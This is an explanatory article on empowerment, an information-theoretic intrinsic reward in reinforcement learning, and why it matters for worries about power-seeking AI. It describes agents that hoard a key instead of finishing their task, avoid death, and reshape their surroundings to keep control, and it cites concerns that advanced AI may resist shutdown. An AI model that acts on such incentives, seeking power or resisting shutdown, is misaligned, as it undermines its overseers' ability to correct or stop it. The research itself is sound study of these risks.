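# Empowerment-maximising objectives and the risk of power-seeking AI

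## What empowerment measures

In artificial intelligence, empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can shape what happens next. An agent that can reach many different futures has high empowerment, and one whose actions change nothing has none. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes.

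Researchers use empowerment both to describe an agent's situation and as an objective, rewarding the agent for being in situations where it has a lot of influence. The second use has drawn attention in AI safety, where a long-standing concern is that a capable system might gather resources and control that its designers never meant it to have. An empowerment objective appears to reward this behaviour. How far the concern holds depends on what empowerment measures, and explaining that requires some reinforcement learning and information theory.

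### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions. An agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot with access to tools, interacts with an environment step by step. The environment's state is a full description of everything relevant at a given moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the door is open. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance.

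An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It often assigns a probability to each action, so the agent can choose different actions in the same state.

A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and training pushes the policy towards a higher total. Later rewards usually count for less, because the calculation multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, and at 1 all future rewards count equally, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with $\gamma$ at 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching it sooner. You can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the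 next step, in which case an interaction with $\gamma$ at 0.95 lasts about 20 steps on average.

A designer usually writes the reward for a particular task, such as delivering a parcel. Empowerment is instead an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own situation. Intrinsic rewards can depend, for example, on how surprising the agent's observations are or how much influence it has.

### Where the idea came from

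Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers as a guide for an agent with no assigned task. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* objects that designers had to invent and adjust a new utility function (a score that ranks situations from worse to better) for every system they built, and suggests that one general function might serve many systems. It points out that players of the board game Othello benefit from keeping many legal moves available, that higher-ranking chimpanzees have a wider choice of mates, and that people with money can do more things than people without it. Its rule of thumb for anyone who does not know what to do is to "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control".

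Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv meant empowerment maximisation as a sensible default for animals and simple robots. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives the biological motive. It argues that evolution shapes animals mainly through death, which is a slow and sparse signal. An animal would do better with some local indication of whether its present situation is good. Sugar concentration can serve this purpose for a bacterium, and a bank balance can for a person, but neither measure transfers to other creatures. In both cases, having more means having more options.

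*Empowerment*, a later review by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), illustrates the same point with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they reach that view without simulating the rest of their lives with and without one. The review also proposes a stronger hypothesis, that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, but describes the evidence for this as inconclusive.

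Counting the actions open to an agent is not a sound way to measure its options, because many actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. The 2005 papers therefore use tools from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to analyse communication over noisy lines.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before you observe it. For a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

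$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits and sixteen have 4, because each doubling of the number of outcomes adds 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because you can nearly always guess the result.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the uncertainty that remains once you know $X$:

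$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose a panel has two buttons and two lights. Each button switches on its own light nine times out of ten and the other light the rest of the time. If someone presses the buttons equally often, you start with 1 bit of uncertainty about which light will come on. Learning which button they pressed reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between button and light is 0.53 bits.

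That figure depends partly on the wiring and partly on the person's habits. Someone who always presses the left button conveys nothing, however good the wiring is. Shannon's channel capacity removes the habits from the calculation. A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each received signal for each signal sent, and its capacity is the greatest mutual information it allows over all ways of choosing the input:

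$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For the panel, pressing the buttons equally often is the best choice, and the capacity is 0.53 bits.

### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the message and its later sensor reading as the signal received. The environment in between is the channel. For an agent in state $s$ that can take $n$ actions in a row, the $n$-step empowerment is

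$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n \mid s).$$

To compute the empowerment of a state $s$, we list every possible sequence of $n$ actions from $s$ and work out the probability that each sequence leads to each final state. We then search for the probability distribution over sequences that makes the final state as informative as possible about which sequence the agent took. The maximum information, in bits, is the empowerment of $s$, and $n$ is the horizon. The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds this maximum in small worlds, but large ones need approximations.

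*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) still starts from the formula, with one common change. The 2005 papers used the agent's sensor reading as the outcome, while many later authors use the state of the environment. The two versions are equivalent when the agent sees the whole state.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment equals $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show.

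Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless open grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences of actions, but they lead to only 61 different cells. Sequences that end in the same cell count only once, so the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits.

Noise lowers the score because overlapping outcomes are harder to tell apart. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, suggest reading the score as the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes. They computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where one move in five goes in a random direction. Converted to bits, the scores range from about 2.2 to 4.0, or about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Scores are higher in the centre than in the corners. They also rise around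 a square where a passenger is waiting, because picking the passenger up gives the taxi another way to change the state of the world. The calculation uses only the rules of movement and pick-up, with no fares and no instruction to carry anyone.

Mutual information by itself does not show that one thing influences another. If a person reads the weather forecast and takes an umbrella on wet days, seeing the umbrella helps you predict the afternoon's rain, even though the umbrella has no effect on it. Empowerment avoids this problem because it is calculated with actions chosen at random, independently of everything else in the world, so any later information about the actions must have come from their effects.

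In this definition, the agent does not adjust its action sequences as it carries them out. Philippe Capdepuy later produced a version with feedback, which Abel and colleagues have extended to arbitrary time intervals. It replaces ordinary mutual information with directed information, which counts only the information flowing from actions to later observations. Feedback can raise the empowerment value, but Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation.

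### A room and a key

In a small example of how empowerment scores work, an agent moves through a building in a deterministic world. It can see exactly where it is, and the horizon is long enough for it to cross the building.

- The agent is switched off. Whatever sequence of actions you write down for it, the result is the same. There is one outcome, and the empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.
- The agent is on, in a closed room, and can finish in any of four places. The empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.
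- The agent is in the same room and has a key. It can finish in one of the four places inside or go through the door to one of twelve places outside, which makes sixteen. The empowerment is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

The agent with the key has 4 bits of empowerment while it is still standing in the room, even if it never opens the door, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. Taking away the key lowers its empowerment to 2 bits, and switching the agent off lowers it to zero.

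Because the scale is logarithmic, large gains in reach can look small. The key increases the number of places the agent can reach from 4 to 16, which adds 2 bits. To gain another 2 bits, the agent would need to reach 64 places, 48 more than it can reach with the key.

By definition, a switched-off agent has zero empowerment. To include a predator in the calculation, Klyubin and colleagues suggested treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which also makes its empowerment zero. Salge and colleagues go further and treat the loss of all empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

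### Why the definition takes a maximum

Letting the agent choose its actions with equal probability would make the mutual information easier to calculate, but Jung and colleagues explain that the result can understate the agent's influence. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, an agent that picks uniformly ends up in the first state 99% of the time. The outcome has the same entropy as the lopsided coin above, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. That figure suggests the agent has almost no influence, although it can choose either state.

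Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same state and the hundredth leads to a different one, so the agent can reliably choose between two states. Channel capacity reflects this because it is a maximum over probability distributions on the actions. The maximum is reached by giving half the probability to the hundredth action and spreading the other half over the remaining 99. The two states are then equally likely and the capacity is 1 bit, so the redundant actions do not reduce it.

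The gap tends to widen with the horizon. In a three-state example from the same paper, one state offers a clean choice between two outcomes, but a wrong move leads into a trap the agent cannot leave. Over one step, uniform choice and capacity both give two effective outcomes. Over five steps, a large share of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, so uniform choice gives only 1.14 effective outcomes, or about 0.19 bits, while capacity still gives two, or 1 bit.

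The distribution that achieves the maximum is part of the calculation and does not describe how an agent behaves. Salge and colleagues state that an agent driven by empowerment does not follow this distribution. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the idea as removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains, meaning the body and what it could be made to do. The drawback is that capacity gives full credit for the hundredth action even if the agent does not know the action exists.

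### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions carry about future states under the policy the agent actually follows. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a paper on AI assistants. The measure uses the agent's actual policy partly because researchers can record what an agent does but not what a more capable policy would have done in its place.

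The calculation starts from a state $s_t$ in which the agent takes an action $a_t$. The agent then carries on with its usual policy for a random number of steps, with a chance of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each one. Call the state at that point $s^+$. The quantity of interest is how much better you can predict $s^+$ if you know which action the agent took:

$$I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+\mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s^+\mid s_t)}\right].$$

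This formula has no maximum, and the discount factor replaces the horizon. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, average the quantity over the states an agent visits to give the agent a single score. One of their tests resembles the example of the room and the key. A language model moved around a five-by-five grid by writing text commands. Its score was very low when immovable boxes confined it to two squares, higher when there was an open route between the boxes, and higher still when it could push the boxes out of the way.

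Effective empowerment can never exceed the capacity of the same channel, and it can be much lower. For the agent with the key, we can treat a whole trip as one action. If the agent picks at random among all sixteen places, its effective empowerment is 4 bits, the same as its capacity. If it ignores the key and picks at random among the four places in the room, its effective empowerment is 2 bits. If it always sits in the same corner, its effective empowerment is 0, the same as that of an agent that is switched off.

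An agent that always walks straight through the door to the same place also gets 0. Its action is certain in advance, so observing it provides no new information. Lucas and Precup report a case of this in a world with two states and two actions. In one of the states, the action fully determines the next state. They trained a policy to make its actions depend as much as possible on what it had observed, and the resulting policy took a fixed action in each state. Its measured empowerment was 0 bits, although the capacity to influence the next state was present throughout.

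A low effective score is weak evidence that an agent lacks influence, because an agent that reliably does one thing can also score low. Varying the agent's instructions helps to separate the two cases, and Song and colleagues did this by giving their agents randomly chosen goals.

### What the horizon and the sensor do to the score

Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as universal, meaning that the same formula applies to any agent in any environment. The score still depends on choices that the person calculating it must make.

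Empowerment depends partly on the horizon, the number of steps over which it is measured. In a ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits, because the agent can reach between two and five cells. At five steps the range is 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 cells, and the scores start to reflect how central a position is. Salge and colleagues point out that a short horizon can miss nearby constraints, since an agent whose walls are just over one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field.

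A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. With 100 steps the agent can reach any of the maze's 100 cells from any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, about 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent can do everything from everywhere, so empowerment gives it no reason to prefer one position over another.

The sensor determines which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues observe that turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right only if the agent's sensors register its hands. In their grid world, they added a box that the agent could push and gave the agent a sensor for the box's position. Five-step empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. Without that sensor, the agent could still push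 the box, but its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box.

Both choices change the scores for the room and the key:

| Situation | Exact position, long horizon | Horizon too short to reach the door | Sensor reports only "inside" or "outside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Closed room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Room with key | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

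An agent's empowerment score depends on the time horizon and the sensor used to calculate it. A key doesn't raise the score if the horizon is too short for the agent to use it. An agent in a closed room scores the same as one that is switched off if the sensor is too coarse to detect the effects of its actions.

Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows about its starting state. If a vehicle's steering is reversed half the time, a driver who cannot tell when it is reversed has no control over whether the vehicle goes left or right, and so has 0 bits of empowerment. A driver who can tell has 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on measures of this type, calls the first value context-free and the second context-dependent, and notes that an agent needs the second if empowerment is to guide its actions.

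An empowerment value in bits means little without the time horizon and sensor used to calculate it, and comparisons between agents are valid only when both are the same.

### Different outcomes, whatever they are worth

Empowerment counts the outcomes that an agent can bring about and tell apart, without assigning them any value. Klyubin and colleagues presented this as the main advantage of using information theory, since a measure that ignores what actions and states mean can apply to both a bacterium and a robot. They also acknowledged that if an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash that its own eyes detected, evolution towards higher empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

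The same indifference extends to outcomes that people care about a great deal. A machine that can either give a patient a drug or withhold it has two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. A machine that can set a lamp to any of sixteen colours has 4 bits. In the building with the locked door, the twelve places outside might be empty corridors or they might be other people's offices, and the key is worth 2 bits either way. Harm to somebody else changes the agent's score only if it alters the range of outcomes the agent can bring about and distinguish. (POWER, a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, does bring in value, by averaging over many possible reward functions.)

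A high empowerment score also does not mean that the agent is well placed for any particular job. Salge and colleagues hoped that maximising empowerment would prepare an agent for a wide range of goals, but they noted that the agent will not seek out a desired state that is not itself highly empowered. For example, a robot that maximises empowerment would not seek out the cupboard where it has to be locked at the end of the working day.

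## How empowerment becomes a reward and what the agent then does

An empowerment score ranks situations, but it does not choose actions. The simplest way to get behaviour from it is to look one step ahead. Jung and colleagues ran this loop in their simulations:

1. Observe the current state.
2. For each available action, use a model of the environment to predict the next state.
3. Compute the $n$-step empowerment of each predicted state.
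4. Take the action that leads to the highest score, and start again.

If an action can have several results, the agent averages their scores, weighted by probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal{E}_n(s').$$

The empowerment score covers $n$ steps, but the agent plans only one step ahead. In a maze, it moves to higher-scoring cells until every neighbouring cell scores lower, then stays there, even if a cell further on scores much higher.

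The action distribution that achieves the capacity is used only in step 3, as part of the score. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent could act on this distribution directly, but its behaviour would be erratic, because the distribution spreads the agent evenly over all the states it can reach.

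A policy can be trained with empowerment as its reward, instead of having the agent look only one step ahead. The agent acts and records what happens. The training program estimates the empowerment of each state the agent visited, uses that estimate as the reward for reaching the state, and adjusts the policy to increase the discounted total reward. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. An agent trained this way can pass through low-empowerment states to reach high-empowerment ones.

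### Adding empowerment to a task reward

A designer can add empowerment to a task reward as a bonus, an option that *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) mentions. The agent then receives $r_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{E}_n(s)$ at each step, where the weight $\beta$ sets how much empowerment counts.

Even a small weight $\beta$ on empowerment can change what the agent does. Suppose the robot in the locked room earns a task reward of 1 for handing in its key, and the discount factor is 0.95. The robot has 4 bits of empowerment with the key and 2 bits without it. Keeping the key gives it 2 extra bits at every step, which add up to $2/(1-0.95) = 40$ bits after discounting. If $\beta$ is above 0.025, the robot earns more total reward by keeping the key and never finishing the task.

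Mohamed and Rezende also suggest rewarding changes in empowerment instead of its level. In the standard form of this method, the bonus for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is $\gamma\,\mathcal{E}(s_{t+1}) - \mathcal{E}(s_t)$. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\mathcal{E}(s_0)$ because the other terms cancel, and this total is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a bonus leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. It can speed up learning, but it gives the robot no lasting reason to keep the key.

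### Exact calculation in small worlds

All of these methods need an estimate of empowerment. In a small world with known rules, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes it to any desired accuracy. It starts by giving every action sequence $a$ the same probability. It then measures how far the results of each sequence stand out from the average result:

$$D_k(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b p(s'\mid s,b)\,p_k(b)}.$$

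Next it multiplies the probability of each sequence by $\exp(D_k(a))$, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The estimate is the average of $D_k(a)$ under the current probabilities, and dividing it by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits.

In the example of the agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state, the hundredth action starts with probability 0.01. Its result is 100 times likelier under that action than on average, so the action's new weight is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The other 99 actions together start with probability 0.99, and their result is $1/0.99$ times likelier than average, so their combined weight is also 1. After one update, the hundredth action has half the probability and the remaining 99 share the rest, which is the right answer. Mohamed and Rezende show that one update is always enough in a deterministic world.

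The number of sequences is a problem because five actions give about 30 billion sequences of fifteen steps. The number of states can be even larger. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values, far too many to list.

Continuous quantities, such as the angle of a pendulum, cause another difficulty. Two different pushes almost never leave a pendulum at exactly the same angle, so every action has its own outcome and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to the simulated movements, so that similar outcomes overlap, and estimated $D_k(a)$ from 200 random samples per sequence. They set the amount of noise by trial and error. With too little, all states still look equally good, and with too much, the agent appears to have no influence anywhere.

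In a deterministic world, counting outcomes is enough to calculate empowerment, and sampling reduces the computation needed. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tried 1,000 random action sequences from each state and counted the different places where the agent ended up. This method misses outcomes that few sequences reach. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and a random sequence leads to one of them 91% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. By their formula, 100 samples find about 6.7 of the ten, which gives an empowerment of 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. Salge and colleagues see some benefit in the error, because it favours outcomes that the agent can reach by several routes and is therefore less likely to lose.

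### The variational lower bound

Mohamed and Rezende of Google DeepMind wanted to estimate empowerment from camera images without a model of the environment. Their method trains a neural network, called a decoder, to infer the agent's actions from the starting and final states. If the decoder infers them accurately, the actions must have affected the final state.

Write $q(a\mid s',s)$ for the probability that the decoder gives to the action sequence $a$. Then

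$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A\mid S',s)\right].$$

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the true mutual information, and equals it when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

The panel with two buttons and two lights shows how the error arises. Each button switches on its own light nine times in ten, and the true value is 0.53 bits. If the left light is on, a correct decoder assigns the left button a probability of 90%, and the bound is 0.53 bits. An overconfident decoder that assigns 99% gives a bound of only 0.32 bits. An untrained decoder that always assigns 50% gives 0 bits, although the wiring has not changed.

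Training alternates between fitting the decoder to the agent's recorded experience and shifting the distribution over action sequences towards those the decoder can identify. Another network learns to output a state's empowerment directly. Mohamed and Rezende checked the estimates against exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in rooms with up to 400 states. In a two-room world, estimates from 20-by-20-pixel images had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values (to two decimal places), and the highest-scoring locations matched.

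The error in the bound affects the agent's behaviour because it is largest where the decoder has had the least training. An unfamiliar place can look like one where the agent has no influence, so the agent may avoid it and never collect the experience that would correct the estimate. Learned models of the environment have the same weakness. Jung and colleagues countered it by raising the scores of actions whose results the model could not predict well, up to the highest possible value when the model was most uncertain.

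### Rewarding the influence the agent actually uses

A simpler reward drops the search for the best action distribution and uses the agent's own policy. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda published in September 2026, derives it as

$$r_t = \log q(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t+1}) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The agent earns most when its action was hard to predict beforehand but is easy to infer from the result. On average, the reward is a lower bound on effective empowerment.

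An agent rewarded for capacity can find a good position and stand still, but one rewarded for effective empowerment gets no reward for doing so. It has to keep varying its actions, and in a spot with four equally good moves it gets the maximum reward of 2 bits per step by choosing among them at random.

Belikov describes several ways in which rewards of this type go wrong:

- If actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor, the agent can raise its score without limit by using a wider range of forces. The designer has to cap the range.
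- A one-step reward misses effects that need two actions. Suppose a light comes on only if the agent's two button presses differ. Neither press on its own tells you anything about the light, so both earn 0 bits, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit.
- A score for whole sequences can count copying as influence. Suppose a robot watches a dealer stack cards and waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, anyone can work out the ten waves from the stack, so the waves and the final state share 10 bits of information. The waving has changed nothing.

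The umbrella problem recurs in the card example because a trained policy reacts to what it sees. Under Belikov's correction, the agent gets credit only for the randomness that remains in each action after it has seen the card, so copying the card earns no credit. But a robot with a notebook can still get the highest score by writing down random symbols.

### Skill discovery

Long action sequences are hard to handle one action at a time. Skill discovery methods give the agent a number $z$ at the start of each run, and the policy learns to behave differently for each number. Each way of behaving is a skill. In Variational Intrinsic Control, which Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra proposed in 2016, the agent earns a reward if the final state reveals which skill it was using. Diversity Is All You Need, by Eysenbach and colleagues, applies the test to every state along the way, with the reward

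$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z).$$

Here $q$ is a classifier that predicts the skill from the state. With eight equally likely skills, the reward reaches its maximum of 3 bits when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct skill. The method also encourages varied actions within each skill, so that the skills differ in where they take the agent, not just in how it moves.

Skills that are easy to tell apart may still be useless. Belikov imagines an agent that starts in the middle of a disc. It can divide the disc into slices, use one for each skill, and earn the full reward without going far from the centre. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner. If the classifier takes whole stretches of movement as input, a robot can earn the reward by waving its arms in a different pattern for each skill. The method also discourages two skills from reaching the same state by different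 means, and doesn't show how to combine skills to achieve something.

### Contrastive estimates

A contrastive estimator turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. A network sees a state and an action, together with the state that really followed and a number of decoys. It has to pick out the real one. If $L$ is the network's average error (its cross-entropy loss) and there are $N$ candidates, the popular InfoNCE method gives the bound

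$$I \ge \log N - L.$$

The estimate can never exceed $\log N$, so with 256 candidates it stops at 8 bits however much influence the agent has.

The choice of decoys causes a more serious error. Programmers usually take them from other moments in the agent's experience, because these are already in memory. Belikov gives the example of a strategy game in which the agent has a base and five workers in daylight. A few seconds later the scene looks almost the same, while the decoys show other parts of the map and other armies. The network can pick the right picture without considering the action at all. What it measures is

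$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'\mid S),$$

and only the last term concerns the agent's influence. The other term is high wherever the future resembles the present. An agent trained on the sum may settle in a few states that are easy to predict. The remedy is to use decoys that could have followed from the same state under other actions. A model of the environment can generate them.

### Central places, keys and boxes

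Mohamed and Rezende's agents worked from images, looked five steps ahead and received no task reward. The empowerment score was highest in the centre of an empty room, where the arms meet in a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world of two rooms. From these places the agent can reach the most other positions within five steps.

Objects affected empowerment scores according to what the agent could do with them. Scores were low around a box that the agent could not move, because it only blocked the way, and high around boxes that the agent could push.

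Another of their worlds had a locked door and a key. The highest scores were around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. No instruction mentioned either object. The agent would collect the key, just as it would go to the centre of an empty room, because doing so would let it reach more.

The agent's incentive to pick up a tool depends on a limited horizon. If the agent has time to fetch the key later and still reach every place behind the door, holding the key now doesn't raise its score. Picking the key up now raises the score when the steps saved let the agent reach more places within the horizon, or when it might otherwise lose the chance to get the key.

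Threats also affected the scores. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and kept the lava out. In a physics simulation, the agent learned to escape a predator that chased it and sent it to a random location after each catch.

### Balancing

Jung and colleagues tested three physical simulations that engineers normally use with a hand-written goal. In the first, a motor at the pivot of a pendulum has to swing it upright but is too weak to do so in one movement. An agent that maximised three-step empowerment swung the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, brought it upright and kept it balanced. Its movements were nearly the same as those of a controller that the researchers had optimised for this goal.

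A weak motor has more influence over an upright pendulum, because a small push can send it either way. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity undoes most of what the motor does.

In the bicycle simulation, a rider who leans more than 12 degrees falls, and after that no action has any effect, so falling means zero empowerment. The agent kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds, and in many of the cases where it failed, no rider could have succeeded. In the third simulation, a two-part gymnast that could apply force only at the hips swung itself up into a handstand and held it. The researchers helped by including a ready-made balancing controller among its three actions, but the agent had to get close to the handstand before that action was useful.

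These results show that empowerment can replace a goal when the goal is to avoid an unrecoverable state. They are weaker evidence that it produces sensible behaviour in general, because Jung and colleagues chose tasks they expected to suit empowerment and looked for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect in each task.

In their review, Salge and colleagues report that with a strong enough motor and certain time steps, the pendulum stays at the bottom. The motor can reach every relevant position from there, so the agent doesn't need to balance the pendulum upright. An agent's drive to reach a better position can therefore weaken as its power grows, at least in a world it already dominates.

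### Rebuilding the surroundings

The agents described so far mostly moved to better places. In Salge and colleagues' 2014 experiments, the agent could also change its surroundings. Its world resembles the computer game *Minecraft* and is made of blocks of earth. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a neighbouring block or put one down, destroy the block it carries, or do nothing. It looks 15 steps ahead, and its score counts only the different positions where it could end up. Changes to the blocks matter only if they affect where the agent can go.

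The researchers put three kinds of agent into identical worlds, each three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and let them act for 1,000 turns. The agents followed the same rule and differed only in their bodies.

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases, which gave it access to the upper levels.
- A flying agent had no use for earth. It dug out the column in the middle and destroyed the blocks.
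- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, since it could never get out of a hole.

You could tell from the finished world which kind of agent had lived there. The climber's and the flyer's worlds also suited agents with other bodies less well. The researchers calculated that, in the climber's final world, both other agents would have had less empowerment than the climber.

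Oddly, the agent that stayed put got part of its score from underground positions that it could reach only by digging, although it never dug and digging would have trapped it. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative measure that counts only the places from which the agent can return.

In another world, a stream of lava separated a small area from a larger one. Touching the lava killed the agent, and its movement commands then stopped working. Starting in the small area, the agent picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed, usually right after the start. The agent only compared scores one step ahead, but its behaviour looks like a plan to reach the other side because each step, including picking up the block, raised the number of places it could reach.

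In the last experiment, lava spread from one corner across open ground. The agent barely reacted for about ten turns, because the lava cut off few of its possible paths, but it responded once its scores began to fall. Different runs ended with an island in the lava, tunnels underground, or a dam with a trench. All runs started from identical conditions and differed only because of random sampling in the empowerment estimate. You could have predicted that the agent would protect its freedom of movement, but not which method it would use.

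These worlds are small, with fewer than 200 block positions, and the agent had a perfect model of how they work. Belikov considers unmodified multi-step empowerment unsuitable for real-time strategy games, where an agent acts many times a second and a decision's results may appear much later. One proposal is to apply empowerment only to high-level choices, such as attacking or expanding, and let learned skills carry them out. The agent would then need a compact description of the strategic situation, and Belikov treats designing one as an open problem.

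### Getting stuck on a controllable object

Empowerment subtracts whatever the agent cannot predict:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s).$$

The agent's reward is higher when the range of outcomes is wide and lower when those outcomes do not follow reliably from its actions. The agent therefore avoids noisy places and prefers those where it has many options and each has a predictable result.

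A simple gadget can satisfy this preference better than the rest of the world. Belikov describes an agent that becomes obsessed with a switch because it has many settings and responds at once. A dial with 1,024 settings gives the agent 10 bits, while the whole building in the earlier example gives the agent with a key only 4. Once the agent has found the dial, it has no reason to look elsewhere. Belikov compares this to people who cannot stop playing a computer game. Similarly, an agent that can change the pixels of a picture is likely to fill it with what looks like random noise, because the reward depends on variety and control, not on whether the picture shows anything.

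Belikov doubts that a better reward formula can solve the problem and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move weakly and imprecisely. Its actions would then have less predictable results, its empowerment would fall, and it would have to leave the dial to find food. Other agents competing for resources could have a similar effect. Belikov presents this as a proposed experiment and reports no results.

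An agent fixated on a dial can still be a safety concern even though it isn't gathering resources, because it loses all its control if somebody takes the dial away or switches it off. The proposed fix also gives the agent a new reason to acquire resources, since energy now determines how much control it has.

### How curiosity differs

Curiosity is the other well-known family of intrinsic rewards. In its simplest form, the agent predicts the next state and earns a reward equal to its prediction error. This reward rises with $H(S'\mid A,s)$, the term that empowerment subtracts. A television showing random static can hold a curious agent indefinitely, because the agent can't predict the next picture, but it offers an empowerment-maximising agent nothing. The dial keeps rewarding an empowerment-maximising agent even after a curious agent has learned what each setting does and lost interest.

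Researchers can make curiosity less vulnerable to noise by rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of the prediction error itself, since the agent cannot get better at predicting static. They can also ignore the parts of the scene that the agent's actions do not affect when computing the reward.

An agent rewarded for novelty goes to places it has rarely visited, so over time it covers the whole world. An agent rewarded for empowerment goes to places from which it can reach many others, and it can stay in one of them for good. In their review, Salge and colleagues describe the two rewards as complementary, because curiosity helps the agent learn how its surroundings work, and empowerment can then be used to identify good states.

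Despite these differences, curious agents can also learn to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Atari and other video games with curiosity as the reward. Death in these games only sent the agent back to the beginning, but the agents still avoided it because they had seen the beginning so often that it no longer surprised them. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites this result as experimental support for the concern that advanced AI systems may resist shutdown.

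An empowerment-maximising agent avoids death for a different reason, and whether it does so depends on what happens in the program when the agent dies. The fallen bicycle and the agent killed by lava scored zero. The predator's victim reappeared at a random location, which it could not control. In the taxi world from Jung and colleagues' paper, by contrast, delivering a passenger ended the episode and returned the taxi to the centre of the grid. Scores rose near the destination because the taxi could choose whether to trigger the restart, which added one more outcome it could bring about.

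## Power sought for its own sake and power sought as a means

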